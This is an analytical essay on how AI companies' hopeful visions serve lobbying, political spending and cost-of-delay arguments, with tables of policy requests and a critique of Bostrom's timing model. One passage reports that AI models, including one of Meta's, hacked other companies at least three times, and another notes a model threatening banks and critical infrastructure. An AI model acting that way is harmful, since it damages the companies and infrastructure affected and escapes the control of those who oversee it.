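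A vision that attracts believers can therefore give those employees some influence, but mainly over managers who are afraid of losing them. Employees who own shares lose money if their lab slows down and its rivals don't. As labs grow rapidly, the early believers also become a smaller part of the staff each year. Some researchers told Axios they expected their bargaining power to shrink as AI took over more of the work of building new models.

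## How are positive visions used in lobbying?

AI companies use positive visions to present requests that would help their business as steps towards a future everyone would want. Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay, for example, combines promises with requests. Government decisions that such essays changed are much harder to find. US policy did shift in the summer of 2026, but mainly because officials feared what new models could do to computer security. The companies also had large political funds and private meetings with officials.

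### Promises and requests in Zuckerberg's essay

In "The Future is for Everyone", published on Meta's site, Zuckerberg promises everyone a personal agent, a tutor with a PhD in every subject, and tools for starting a business. He predicts "more employment over time rather than less". He and his wife, Priscilla Chan, had hoped that the research they fund would help cure or prevent all diseases this century, and he now expects this "much sooner".

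Zuckerberg's requests to the US government come later, mostly in the passages on risk. One concerns distillation, which means training a model on the output of another, usually stronger, model. He doesn't always connect a request to a benefit, so some of the pairings below are interpretations.

| Promised benefit | Request | Effect on Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Free or cheap AI for billions of people, and jobs near data centres | Faster construction of data centres and power supply | Helps: Meta planned capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026 |
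| Leading American open models | Fewer restrictions on training data | Helps: writers and artists are suing Meta over the use of their work |
| Leading American open models | Freedom to distil other models | Helps: Meta could learn from stronger rivals |
| AI that spreads democratic values | Continued export controls on chips | Helps: the controls hold back Chinese competitors |
| New abilities in everyone's hands quickly | No policy that delays American releases, even by a month | Helps Meta and every other American lab |
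| Access to the best open models from any country | No ban on foreign open models | Mixed: it keeps Chinese competitors in the market |
| Safer critical infrastructure | Labs share unfinished models and engineers with the government | Mixed: it costs staff time and secrecy but might prevent delays |
| Faster cures | Quicker approval of new treatments | Little direct effect |

Platformer pointed out most of the advantages for Meta. They are real, but a request can serve a company and still be good policy. The two mixed requests are better evidence of Zuckerberg's motives because they could hurt Meta. A ban on Chinese open models would remove competitors to Meta's own from the American market, but it might also make it easier for a government to ban Meta's next. Sharing unfinished models would expose Meta's research, but PPC Land describes the offer as trading early access for faster releases.

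Zuckerberg also attached some money and products to his promises. On the day of the essay, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model that can run on a personal computer. The essay also mentions a new fund for communities near Meta's data centres. It gives no amount, but Axios' *Zuckerberg*, which draws on an interview with him, put the fund's starting value at $1 billion.

PPC Land's word counts suggest that he wrote the essay for policymakers in Washington. It uses "balance of power" 23 times and "national security" eight times. It doesn't mention advertising, Facebook, Instagram or the European Union, although EU rules on labelling AI content had taken effect eight days before it was published. Its only dollar figure is a $50,000 bonus for teachers in a Louisiana parish where Meta is building a data centre. It omits Meta's capital spending, which was $31.08 billion in the previous quarter.

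Zuckerberg, like Altman and Amodei, left out revenue. The omission matters more in his case because he argues that AI's greatest contribution will be "invention, not automation", but Meta's Advantage+ system automates work that advertising buyers used to do. PPC Land reports that the system brings in revenue at a rate of more than $75 billion a year.

Daly, a technology blogger, called the essay "a shareholder letter dressed up as a humanitarian manifesto". He argued that better advertising can no longer justify Meta's spending, but that the market for giving every human being a superintelligence is large enough to justify any amount. Platformer objected to Zuckerberg's presentation of the Louisiana project as a model of cooperation with local people. Meta negotiated the project under dozens of non-disclosure agreements, with up to $10 billion in sales-tax breaks, and state officials held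 no public meeting before announcing it.

### Is concentrated power the main danger?

Zuckerberg's argument about power deserves an answer whatever his motives. He says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today. He applies the same reasoning to hacking and business.

His argument is strongest when he applies it to the labs. He thinks the most dangerous thing a lab could do is train a powerful model and keep it to itself, since nobody outside could check what it did. An AI that improved itself might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of computing power. With a gain that large, a lab with 1% of the world's computing power would have an effective capacity slightly greater than everyone else's combined.

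Critics of Meta share part of this worry. The Platformer column calls concentrated AI power "terrifying", and Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" includes a company seizing power among its dangers. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open-source AI, but added that only Meta would gain if everyone used Meta's systems. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* accepts the danger but replies that "access is not power", because a person who gets an agent from a huge platform doesn't control the AI behind it.

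Zuckerberg's remedy is less convincing than his diagnosis. Two equally good lawyers can cancel each other out in court, but attack and defense in biology may not balance that way. Amodei argued in a post for Anthropic that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Zuckerberg answers that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He would adjust the strategy if harmful examples emerged, which might work for small attacks, but the first example could be a pandemic.

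His own point about self-improving AI also weakens his argument, because personal agents for billions of people wouldn't stop the lab with 1% of the computing power. He proposes that Meta and other companies together reserve the "significant majority" of their capacity for people's own goals, but he gives no figure and no way to check that they comply.

He also argues that people won't adopt agents that act against their interests, so by the time billions of people use agents, the problem of aligning them to individuals' interests will have been solved. Social media is a counterexample, since billions of people use its feeds, which Altman cited in "The Gentle Singularity" as an example of misaligned AI. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, asked Chan and Ortutay why Meta thought anyone could control something so much more capable. By then, AI models,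 including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies at least three times.

### The rival blueprints of summer 2026

Zuckerberg was answering several competitors who had published their own plans that summer. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can ground unsafe aircraft. Outside experts would test the largest models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals.

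Altman followed with an article in the *Financial Times* on July 1. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he wanted a forum that would agree on standards and give access to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules".

Hassabis had mostly described his hopes in interviews before July 14, when he published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. In it, he predicted a change perhaps ten times as large as the Industrial Revolution and ten times as fast. He proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the American securities industry pays for and the government oversees. Labs would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The tests could later become compulsory, and the body could also coordinate a slowdown.

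The next text was a joint letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Jensen Huang, the chipmaker's head, promoted on July 24. The letter defends open-weight models, which Meta calls open source. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, it appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models. The letter began with 25 signatories, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies by August 2, including OpenAI, which had signed late.

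Amodei replied on July 27 that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open models. He requested tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

| Author | Future | Main danger | Rule requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Advanced AI available to all who follow common rules | One country dominates AI | A US-led international forum that sets standards |
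| Hassabis | Abundance and a golden age of science | A race that outpaces understanding | Testing by an industry-funded body under federal oversight |
| Huang and co-signers | AI at work in factories, hospitals, farms and schools | Dependence on a few closed models | No premature restrictions on open models |
| Amodei | Very fast growth and new medicines | Dictatorships get ahead, or models cause disasters | Mandatory testing, chip controls and limits on distillation |
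| Zuckerberg | A superintelligent agent for every person | One company, government or AI gains control | Faster construction, early government access and no delays |

The futures are broadly compatible, but the executives disagree about rules where their businesses differ. Zuckerberg wants freedom to distil, while Amodei wants to stop rivals doing it on an industrial scale. Nvidia sells chips, and the letter Huang promoted contains no call for limits on selling them. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all want outside testing, which their companies can afford more easily than a start-up can. Axios reported fears of "regulatory capture", in which safety rules end up protecting the largest firms. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities whose models fall below the frontier, and Amodei would apply his rules only above a threshold of computing power. These exemptions limit the risk of capture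 but don't remove it.

A legislator who knew only that an author expected AI to cure diseases couldn't guess which of these rules he would support.

### OpenAI and the "Intelligence Age"

OpenAI has used the language of Altman's 2024 essay in its policy papers. In its March 2025 response to the White House's request for ideas for a national AI Action Plan, the company cited Altman and told officials that the country was at the doorstep of the "Intelligence Age". It asked for "freedom of intelligence", which meant protecting people's access to AI from both autocratic governments and excessive regulation at home. Its practical requests included a federal policy to override state AI laws, permission to train on copyrighted material, export controls, and more data centres and power stations.

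The White House's July 2025 Action Plan set out its own vision of "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance" all at once. It supported faster permits for data centres and told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money. The plan left out copyright, though Trump sided with the labs on copyright when he launched it.

The administration had already chosen its direction when OpenAI made its apparently successful case. Trump ordered the plan in a January 2025 executive order on removing barriers to American AI. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. OpenAI wrote to the White House in March, as did thousands of others, many with similar requests. OpenAI's vision suited what officials wanted to hear, so it is nearly impossible to tell whether it persuaded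 them.

In 2025 OpenAI invoked the Intelligence Age when it asked for protection from bureaucracy, but in 2026 it used the same language while supporting more bureaucracy. In April 2026 it published "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", and Altman compared the response he wanted to the New Deal, the US government's programme against the Great Depression. Critics called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to Goldman's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). In another paper in June, OpenAI proposed that an evaluator assess new models but gave it no power to block them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that OpenAI had left much of the work of building this system to policymakers. By the summer OpenAI supported mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models, according to an article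 published by Encode, a group that campaigns on AI safety.

Events explain the government's change of course better than any essay does. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had shown that a model could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. Over about five weeks in June and July 2026, the administration intervened twice to restrict or delay access to new models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's. Officials privately admitted to Axios that a completely hands-off approach could not last. Amodei published his June essay near the start of this period, but he wrote it partly in response to Mythos and thanked the administration for an executive order it had already issued. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that Amodei used Mythos as his leading example of the danger.

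His proposed regulator also met open resistance. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued that it would handicap the United States against China and called it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for queues. During that dispute in August, Amodei conceded that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", according to Fortune (2026).

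### The money behind the message

The companies and their leaders also paid for political campaigns, mainly through super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates). Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, began in August 2025. Its main opponent, Public First, followed a few months later.

| Group | Main backers | Aim | Money |
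|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman | Light regulation and one national rulebook | More than $140 million raised with its affiliates by April 2026 |
| Public First | Anthropic, and Amodei personally | Stronger safeguards | $20 million from Anthropic early in 2026, and $1 million from Amodei |
| Meta's four committees | Meta | Fewer state AI laws and more data centres | $65 million planned for 2026 |

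The first total comes from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Andreessen and Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million. Anthropic gave money to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that it not be used on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Such a gift can still pay for a group's other expenses, freeing other donations for campaigns.

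Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliate of Leading the Future, announced a $10 million advertising campaign in late 2025 to promote AI's benefits and a national AI law. Those advertisements presented something like a positive vision to the public, but advertisements for candidates often didn't. American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, spent heavily in Texas primaries, but The Texas Tribune (2026) described one advertisement for a candidate there that never mentioned AI. If voters don't hear about AI, a candidate's victory isn't evidence that the vision convinced them.

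The largest fight was over the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. The two networks spent $21.3 million on his Democratic primary by Sledge's count, and Fortune (2026) put the total at $27 million including other groups. Leading the Future spent its share, about $8 million, opposing him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. On election night, Lasher told both AI companies that he would not take direction from either of them.

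Bores's defeat was not typical of that day's primaries. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that a Utah legislator who supported AI safety rules won despite pressure from the White House. Both networks also had high win rates. An article reposted by the office of Democratic Rep. Ted Lieu found that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, with two still to vote. Public First had won 10 of its 11 races.

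A committee's win record means little if it backs candidates who would have won anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, showed this most clearly for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, whose methods the AI groups copied. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White concluded that most of the money the crypto and AI industries spent on competitive races went to losing candidates.

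AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to White's tracker. Sledge found that a few days before the November election, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most they spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that night, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

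The $79 million doesn't include state races, where Meta's committees were active. A donor can also gain from spending on a losing race, because legislators may avoid a subject for fear of becoming the next target. By contrast, Public First's Brad Carson claimed in the article Encode published that pressure from his side had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. OpenAI declined to comment on the group, and it had other reasons to do so after the events of the summer.

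### What would show that a vision changed a decision?

Zuckerberg's request for labs to share unfinished models could help test whether his essay influences policy, because his rivals asked mainly for checks on finished models. If a federal agency adopted the idea, investigators would need to find out whether Meta's lobbyists had suggested it before August 10 and whether officials were already considering it. Early drafts, emails and meeting records could show where the idea came from. If it first appeared in a draft written after the essay, with a note citing Zuckerberg, that would be good evidence that the essay had influenced the rule.

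Officials' support for a company's proposal would not show that the positive vision had persuaded them. They might have liked the technical proposal and ignored the passages about AI tutors and medical cures. An experiment could test this by giving some legislative staff the full essay and others only the policy requests, then comparing how many in each group supported the requests. Even then, staff members' survey answers would be weak evidence of how Congress would vote.

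It is hard to judge whether published visions influence policy, because the executives who write them also have direct access to officials. Hassabis discussed his plan with the administration before he published it and told reporters that he was hearing "very positive" noises, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reported that Altman used White House meetings mainly to preview what OpenAI's Astra model could do. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) described how AI executives sat beside heads of government at the G7 meeting in June and offered them a plan for common standards. If a government adopts one of these plans, the published essay will be only one of several possible reasons. An essay's influence would be clearer if officials copied its proposal into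 a law and its writer had no lobbyists, campaign money or model to demonstrate.

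## How are positive visions used to justify building AI quickly?

The cost-of-delay argument holds that slowing AI is wrong because people die or suffer while they wait for its benefits. It depends on a positive vision, since waiting costs nobody anything if the benefits aren't coming. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. Advanced AI will bring large benefits, such as cures for the diseases that kill most people.
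2. The benefits will arrive sooner if companies build it faster.
3. In the meantime, people will die or suffer whom it could have helped.
4. Building it faster adds little risk.
5. Therefore slowing it down is wrong.

Most of the disagreement is about the risk from AI. If the vision is right, a delay that doesn't improve safety means that people die whom AI could have saved. But a one-year delay that lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save more people now alive than would die because of it. Some advocates of speed also argue that a less careful rival will otherwise build advanced AI first, which would matter even if AI never cured a disease.

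### "A form of murder"

Marc Andreessen makes the argument most bluntly in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which is largely a list of short statements beginning "We believe". He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology has no limit. He says markets and technology together form a "techno-capital machine", fed by intelligence and energy, that makes everything cheaper for ever. He thinks the Earth could easily support 50 billion people, with more settling in space. Fortune (2023) noted that he described the machine's upward spiral without mentioning hundreds of years of market crashes.

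Near the end, Andreessen lists his enemies, which he says are bad ideas and not bad people. They include "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that people should hold back a new technology until they know it is safe. He also lists "patron saints", including two founders of effective accelerationism, a movement that, according to Pérez-Urbina, turns faster technological change into a moral imperative.

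Marc Andreessen's "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" names car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire as causes of death that AI could fix, and concludes that slowing AI is "a form of murder". But murder requires intent, and a legislator who delays a model to test it doesn't want patients to die. Drug regulators routinely make this tradeoff. Some patients die during a year of testing because they needed a good drug, while others are saved from a bad one. By Andreessen's reasoning, rushing the release of a deadly AI must also be murder.

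Andreessen's case for building AI quickly leaves out the danger. He dismisses existential risk as one of the slogans of a "demoralization campaign" and assumes without argument that speed is safe. The closest he comes to an argument is a comparison with nuclear power, whose rejection he calls perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. The comparison supports his case only if the worst possible AI accident is about as bad as the worst reactor accident.

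The labs' leaders make milder arguments. Altman weighs the upside against the risks without accusing anyone of killing. Zuckerberg opposes delaying American releases by even a month, but in the passage Axios quoted he cites foreign competition, not patients. Amodei ends "The Adolescence of Technology" with "We have no time to lose". In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom takes this ending as a sign that Amodei sees himself as a superhero and might launch superintelligence without asking anyone. It could equally mean that dealing with the dangers is urgent, and Amodei has since called for a slower pace.

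### How fast could the cures arrive?

Amodei's forecast for biology is the best-known support for the claim about benefits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is sympathetic to building superintelligence soon but doubts that systems just short of it would quickly reduce deaths. He writes that new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach enough people to matter globally. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report a similar doubt about the whole economy, that even the most brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production.

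The COVID vaccines are a good test of this because the design stage was short. Moderna designed its vaccine in two days in January 2020. Testing and approval took until December, and a year after that fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any COVID vaccine. An AI that could design vaccines instantly would have saved two days, though a clever enough one might also have helped plan the trials and the factories.

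Early results for drugs discovered with AI also suggest that the later stages of development are the hard part. In 2024 Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 such drugs had passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, well above the usual rate. But only 4 of 10 had passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, and that is about the usual rate. The sample is tiny and today's models are much more capable, so the second figure may improve. If it did, the gain would be large, because around nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail.

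Amodei argues that very effective drugs need smaller trials. This is convincing for vaccines against a spreading disease, where the effect shows within months. It is less convincing for drugs that prevent Alzheimer's or slow ageing, because researchers may have to wait years to see who stays healthy, unless AI finds an early sign in the body that regulators accept as proof that the drug works.

Delaying AI can do harm even when drug trials are slow. If every cure takes eight years to test, building the AI a year later still delays each cure by a year. The loss is smaller only when drugs have to queue for trials. If hospitals can run only so many trials at once, a thousand extra drug candidates will wait behind the ones already there, and it matters little whether they join this year or next. In that case, governments could save more lives by paying for trials and factories than by hurrying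 the next model.

### What a year of delay costs

For people now alive, a delay of T years saves more lives than it costs if:

(cut in catastrophe risk) × (population) > (share of deaths AI would prevent) × (deaths a year) × T

The world has about 8.2 billion people, and about 62 million of them die each year. If AI would prevent every death, a one-year delay would lead to 62 million deaths, or about 0.76% of the population. The delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.76 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9%. If AI would prevent only a quarter of deaths, the break-even point falls to 0.19 points. Even if Zuckerberg's one-month delay to a release delayed every cure by a month, it would lead to at most 5.2 million deaths and break even at 0.06 points.

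*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform people at everything. These are guesses, but they show what an advocate of speed has to believe. If Amodei's whole range were a risk of extinction, a year's delay would break even if it removed between a thirteenth and a thirty-third of that risk. His phrase also covers smaller disasters, so the break-even fraction is higher.

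*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes haste, but it sets out the best reasons for doubting that an extra year would make AI safer. On this argument, safety researchers learn most from studying powerful models, and results from weaker ones may not carry over. They may also need powerful models as assistants. If so, slowing AI would slow safety research too, and part of the extra year would be wasted. The reply is that a lab in a hurry skips tests it already knows how to run, and extra time would let it run them even if the science didn't advance.

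Waiting also carries risks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes the risk from each new step in capability from the risk posed by models that already exist. According to the paper, a pause stops only the first, so a month of extra research is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of later development by more than the risk existing models pose during that month. The supply of computing power may also keep growing during a pause, so a lab that waits could develop AI faster than before when it resumes.

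### Counting years of life and future people

Counting lives treats the deaths of a 90-year-old and a child as equal losses. Counting years of life instead lowers the break-even point for a one-year delay from 0.76 to 0.28 points, if AI would give each person it saves another 15 ordinary years and a catastrophe would cost the average person 40. This favours caution. If AI would let everyone live for many centuries, the break-even point rises back to about 0.7 points, because both the people who die waiting and the victims of a catastrophe would lose those centuries.

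Counting future generations changes the answer far more. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live around the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. At ten billion people per star, each second of delay in settling them would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. This looks like the most extreme possible argument against delay, and Bostrom admits that a utilitarian might at first take it as a reason to move as fast as possible.

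He draws the opposite conclusion, that safety should be utilitarians' first, second, third and fourth priority. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so by his reasoning, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

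| What counts | Cut in risk that justifies a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| Lives now, if AI would prevent every death | 0.76 points |
| Lives now, if AI would prevent a quarter of deaths | 0.19 points |
| Years of life, if AI adds 15 years for each person it saves | 0.28 points |
| Years of life, if AI lets everyone live about 1,400 years | about 0.7 points |
| All future generations | less than 0.0000001 points |

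Someone who gives future people even a small weight will end up much closer to the last row than to the first. Bostrom noted an exception for people who hold a "person-affecting" view, which in his version rules out creating extra happy people as a reason to act. On this view, extinction is bad mainly because it harms the people alive at the time. Bostrom wrote that those who hold it should care more about speed, because the benefits have to come before the people alive at the time die.

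### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe, whereas humanity isn't safe if it declines to build superintelligence. About 170,000 people already die every day.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have on average 40 years left to live. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Launching then raises life expectancy if

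(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk of extinction below about 97%. The number is startling, but it depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. If people valued each future year 3% less than the one before, a common assumption in economics, the same 1,400 years would justify a risk of only about 44%.

A high limit also says little about hurrying, because the choice is rarely between now and never. Bostrom's next model asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay, in years, is

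t = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r) / (m − n)],

where p is the risk of extinction at an immediate launch, r the rate at which research reduces it, m the yearly death rate before superintelligence and n the rate afterwards. When the expression in square brackets is below 1, the model recommends launching at once. Very fast and very slow progress both favour short waits, since in one case the work is soon done and in the other waiting achieves little.

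The model has a weakness that makes delay look too expensive. Bostrom turns 40 remaining years into a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year. Among 8.2 billion people that would mean 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number and the 170,000 a day that he cites himself. Most people die old, so a short delay costs fewer lives than a constant rate implies. Putting the actual rate of 0.76% into his formula lengthens most of the waits considerably:

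| Risk at immediate launch | Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best delay, Bostrom | Best delay at the actual death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | none |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 20 years |

The longest delays in the last column are somewhat too long, because people now alive would age during the wait and their death rate would rise. Even so, the correction matters most in the range of risk that Amodei has given. Bostrom's model also has death rates falling as soon as superintelligence arrives, although he expects trials and production to delay the benefits of slightly weaker systems.

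A later version of the model separates the time before superintelligence is possible from a pause just before its release. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks and months after a finished system exists, because researchers can then test it and use it to help them. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing for a few months or years, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This supports Andreessen's haste only until the system exists. It also requires a company to stop when its product is most valuable, and Bostrom says that testing helps only if decision-makers let the results change their plans.

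He gives many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, it could come too early and discredit later pauses, drive the work underground or into military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Replies to Bostrom

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shocked Haggstrom because Bostrom had done so much to make extinction a serious subject. Haggstrom accuses him of preparing an excuse, so that if anyone calls the conclusion reckless, he can answer that he was only exploring one moral view. Haggstrom also complains that the model sometimes recommends launching immediately even at a 95% risk. That is true, but in the basic model it happens only if safety research makes no progress. In the paper's online tables, the advice for the same case changes to "never" if each future year counts for 3% less than the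 one before.

Haggstrom's complaint about consent is harder to answer because, unlike a patient offered surgery, people could not refuse superintelligence once a company had launched it. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be offered a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1% risk of everyone dying in 2030.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, commented on the paper that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a calculation about their own years of life leaves these wishes out. Bostrom replied that although parents want longer timelines for their children's sake, children want shorter ones for their parents' sake. He said a future paper might address the wish for humanity to survive. This is a large omission, because the best delay would be longer if people now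 alive cared even modestly about humanity's survival.

Another commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom answered that the view he examined might be one component of a more plausible ethics, and that philosophers often work out what follows from a position they don't fully accept. Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison as a general argument for acceleration and forget its conditions, which Bostrom conceded was plausible.

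In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) had already raised a worry about who makes the decision. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but he found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. A lab's founder may also expect glory and a fortune from success, so the founder's acceptable risk could be much higher than everyone else's.

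### "Someone less careful will get there first"

The argument from rivals is that if one company or country slows down, another will build the same technology anyway, with less care or worse intentions. One side's delay would then forgo the benefits without reducing the risk, and might even increase it. This argument doesn't depend on any claim about cures. Amodei's plan for democracies to stay ahead and Zuckerberg's complaint about lost months both rely on it, and Andreessen writes that technologically weak democracies lose to autocratic rivals. Politicians use it too. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence.

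Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind a national race. Very powerful AI is possible soon, the country that controls it could dominate all others, it matters a great deal which country that is, and some rival is racing or probably will. If racing carries no extra danger, the situation resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best for itself by doing what harms them both. In their illustration, higher numbers are better:

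| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| A races | A 4, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

A scores higher by racing, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that a race endangers the winner too. It leaves less time for alignment and gives the side falling behind a reason to start a war before it loses. Suppose this danger lowers everyone's payoff by two points whenever anyone races. If B holds back, A now gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by racing. If B races, A gets −2 by holding back and 0 by racing. A's best choice now depends on what it expects B to do.

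Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and warned that an American sprint might provoke it to start. They also doubt that getting there first would bring as large an advantage as it seems. Some analysts expect spies to erase a lead quickly, and others think countries could protect their nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligent opponent. If a country that comes second can recover, it has less reason to take great risks to come first.

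Supporters of a race can answer that intentions change and that AI systems, unlike missiles, cannot be counted by satellite. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about counting, but use it to explain why a race could lead to war by miscalculation. Bostrom includes secret cheating among the ways an international pause could fail. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), however, argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium if their leaders believe that the winner of the race could die with the losers.

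The argument is weaker between American labs. Each can say that its competitors are less careful, but they can't all be right, and Congress could slow them all equally. Foreign labs would still be a concern, but a country that is ahead can use part of its lead to work on safety. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no treaty and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. When he wrote, the leading developers were only a few months apart, so such a pause would be short. But in many cases the best pause in his model is also about a few months long, provided that the leader waits until it has the finished system before pausing.

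## Why do researchers outside the labs write positive visions, and do visions persuade the public?

Some of the people who most want to restrain AI also write positive visions. They want to give governments and engineers a goal, to show that caution doesn't mean refusing the benefits, and to describe futures other than those the companies describe. There is little evidence that positive visions persuade the public. Researchers have tested the effects of headlines and a talk, but not whole essays, and polls show that Americans are about as worried now as they were in 2023, before most of the well-known visions appeared.

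### Why people worried about AI want hopeful pictures

The philosopher Will MacAskill works at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how society should prepare for superintelligence. In *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), he writes that companies are racing to build superintelligence, yet "almost no one has articulated a positive vision" of what comes afterwards. Amodei's essay is a partial exception, though it covers only the first 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. MacAskill expects many huge problems to arrive at once and thinks people need a "north star" to decide which to tackle first.

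Aguirre's nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns against unsafe superintelligence, but it also calls for hopeful visions. Its *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* argues that warnings are common while such visions are "in short supply", and credits *Star Trek* with inspiring real innovation. One example is weak evidence that hopeful fiction usually inspires innovation. A guest on a Future of Life Institute podcast complained that people associate optimism with "a certain kind of Silicon Valley libertarianism", and asked for "more pluralistic visions".

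Safety campaigners also want to show that they offer more than a ban. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, revised 2025) calls for a halt to the most dangerous kind of AI, but its chapter *Engineering the future* describes what to build instead. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants an alternative to both haste and gloom. His *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) proposes speeding up the technologies that protect people.

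### Four projects and what they require

| Project | Future | What to build | What to forbid or limit | Who ran or published it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldbuilding contest, 2022 | Many different worlds in 2045, all with AGI | Each team decides | Each team decides | Future of Life Institute |
| *Keep the Future Human* | People stay in control and use AI as a tool | Secure chips, provably safe software, public science programmes | AI that is autonomous, general and highly capable at once | Future of Life Institute |
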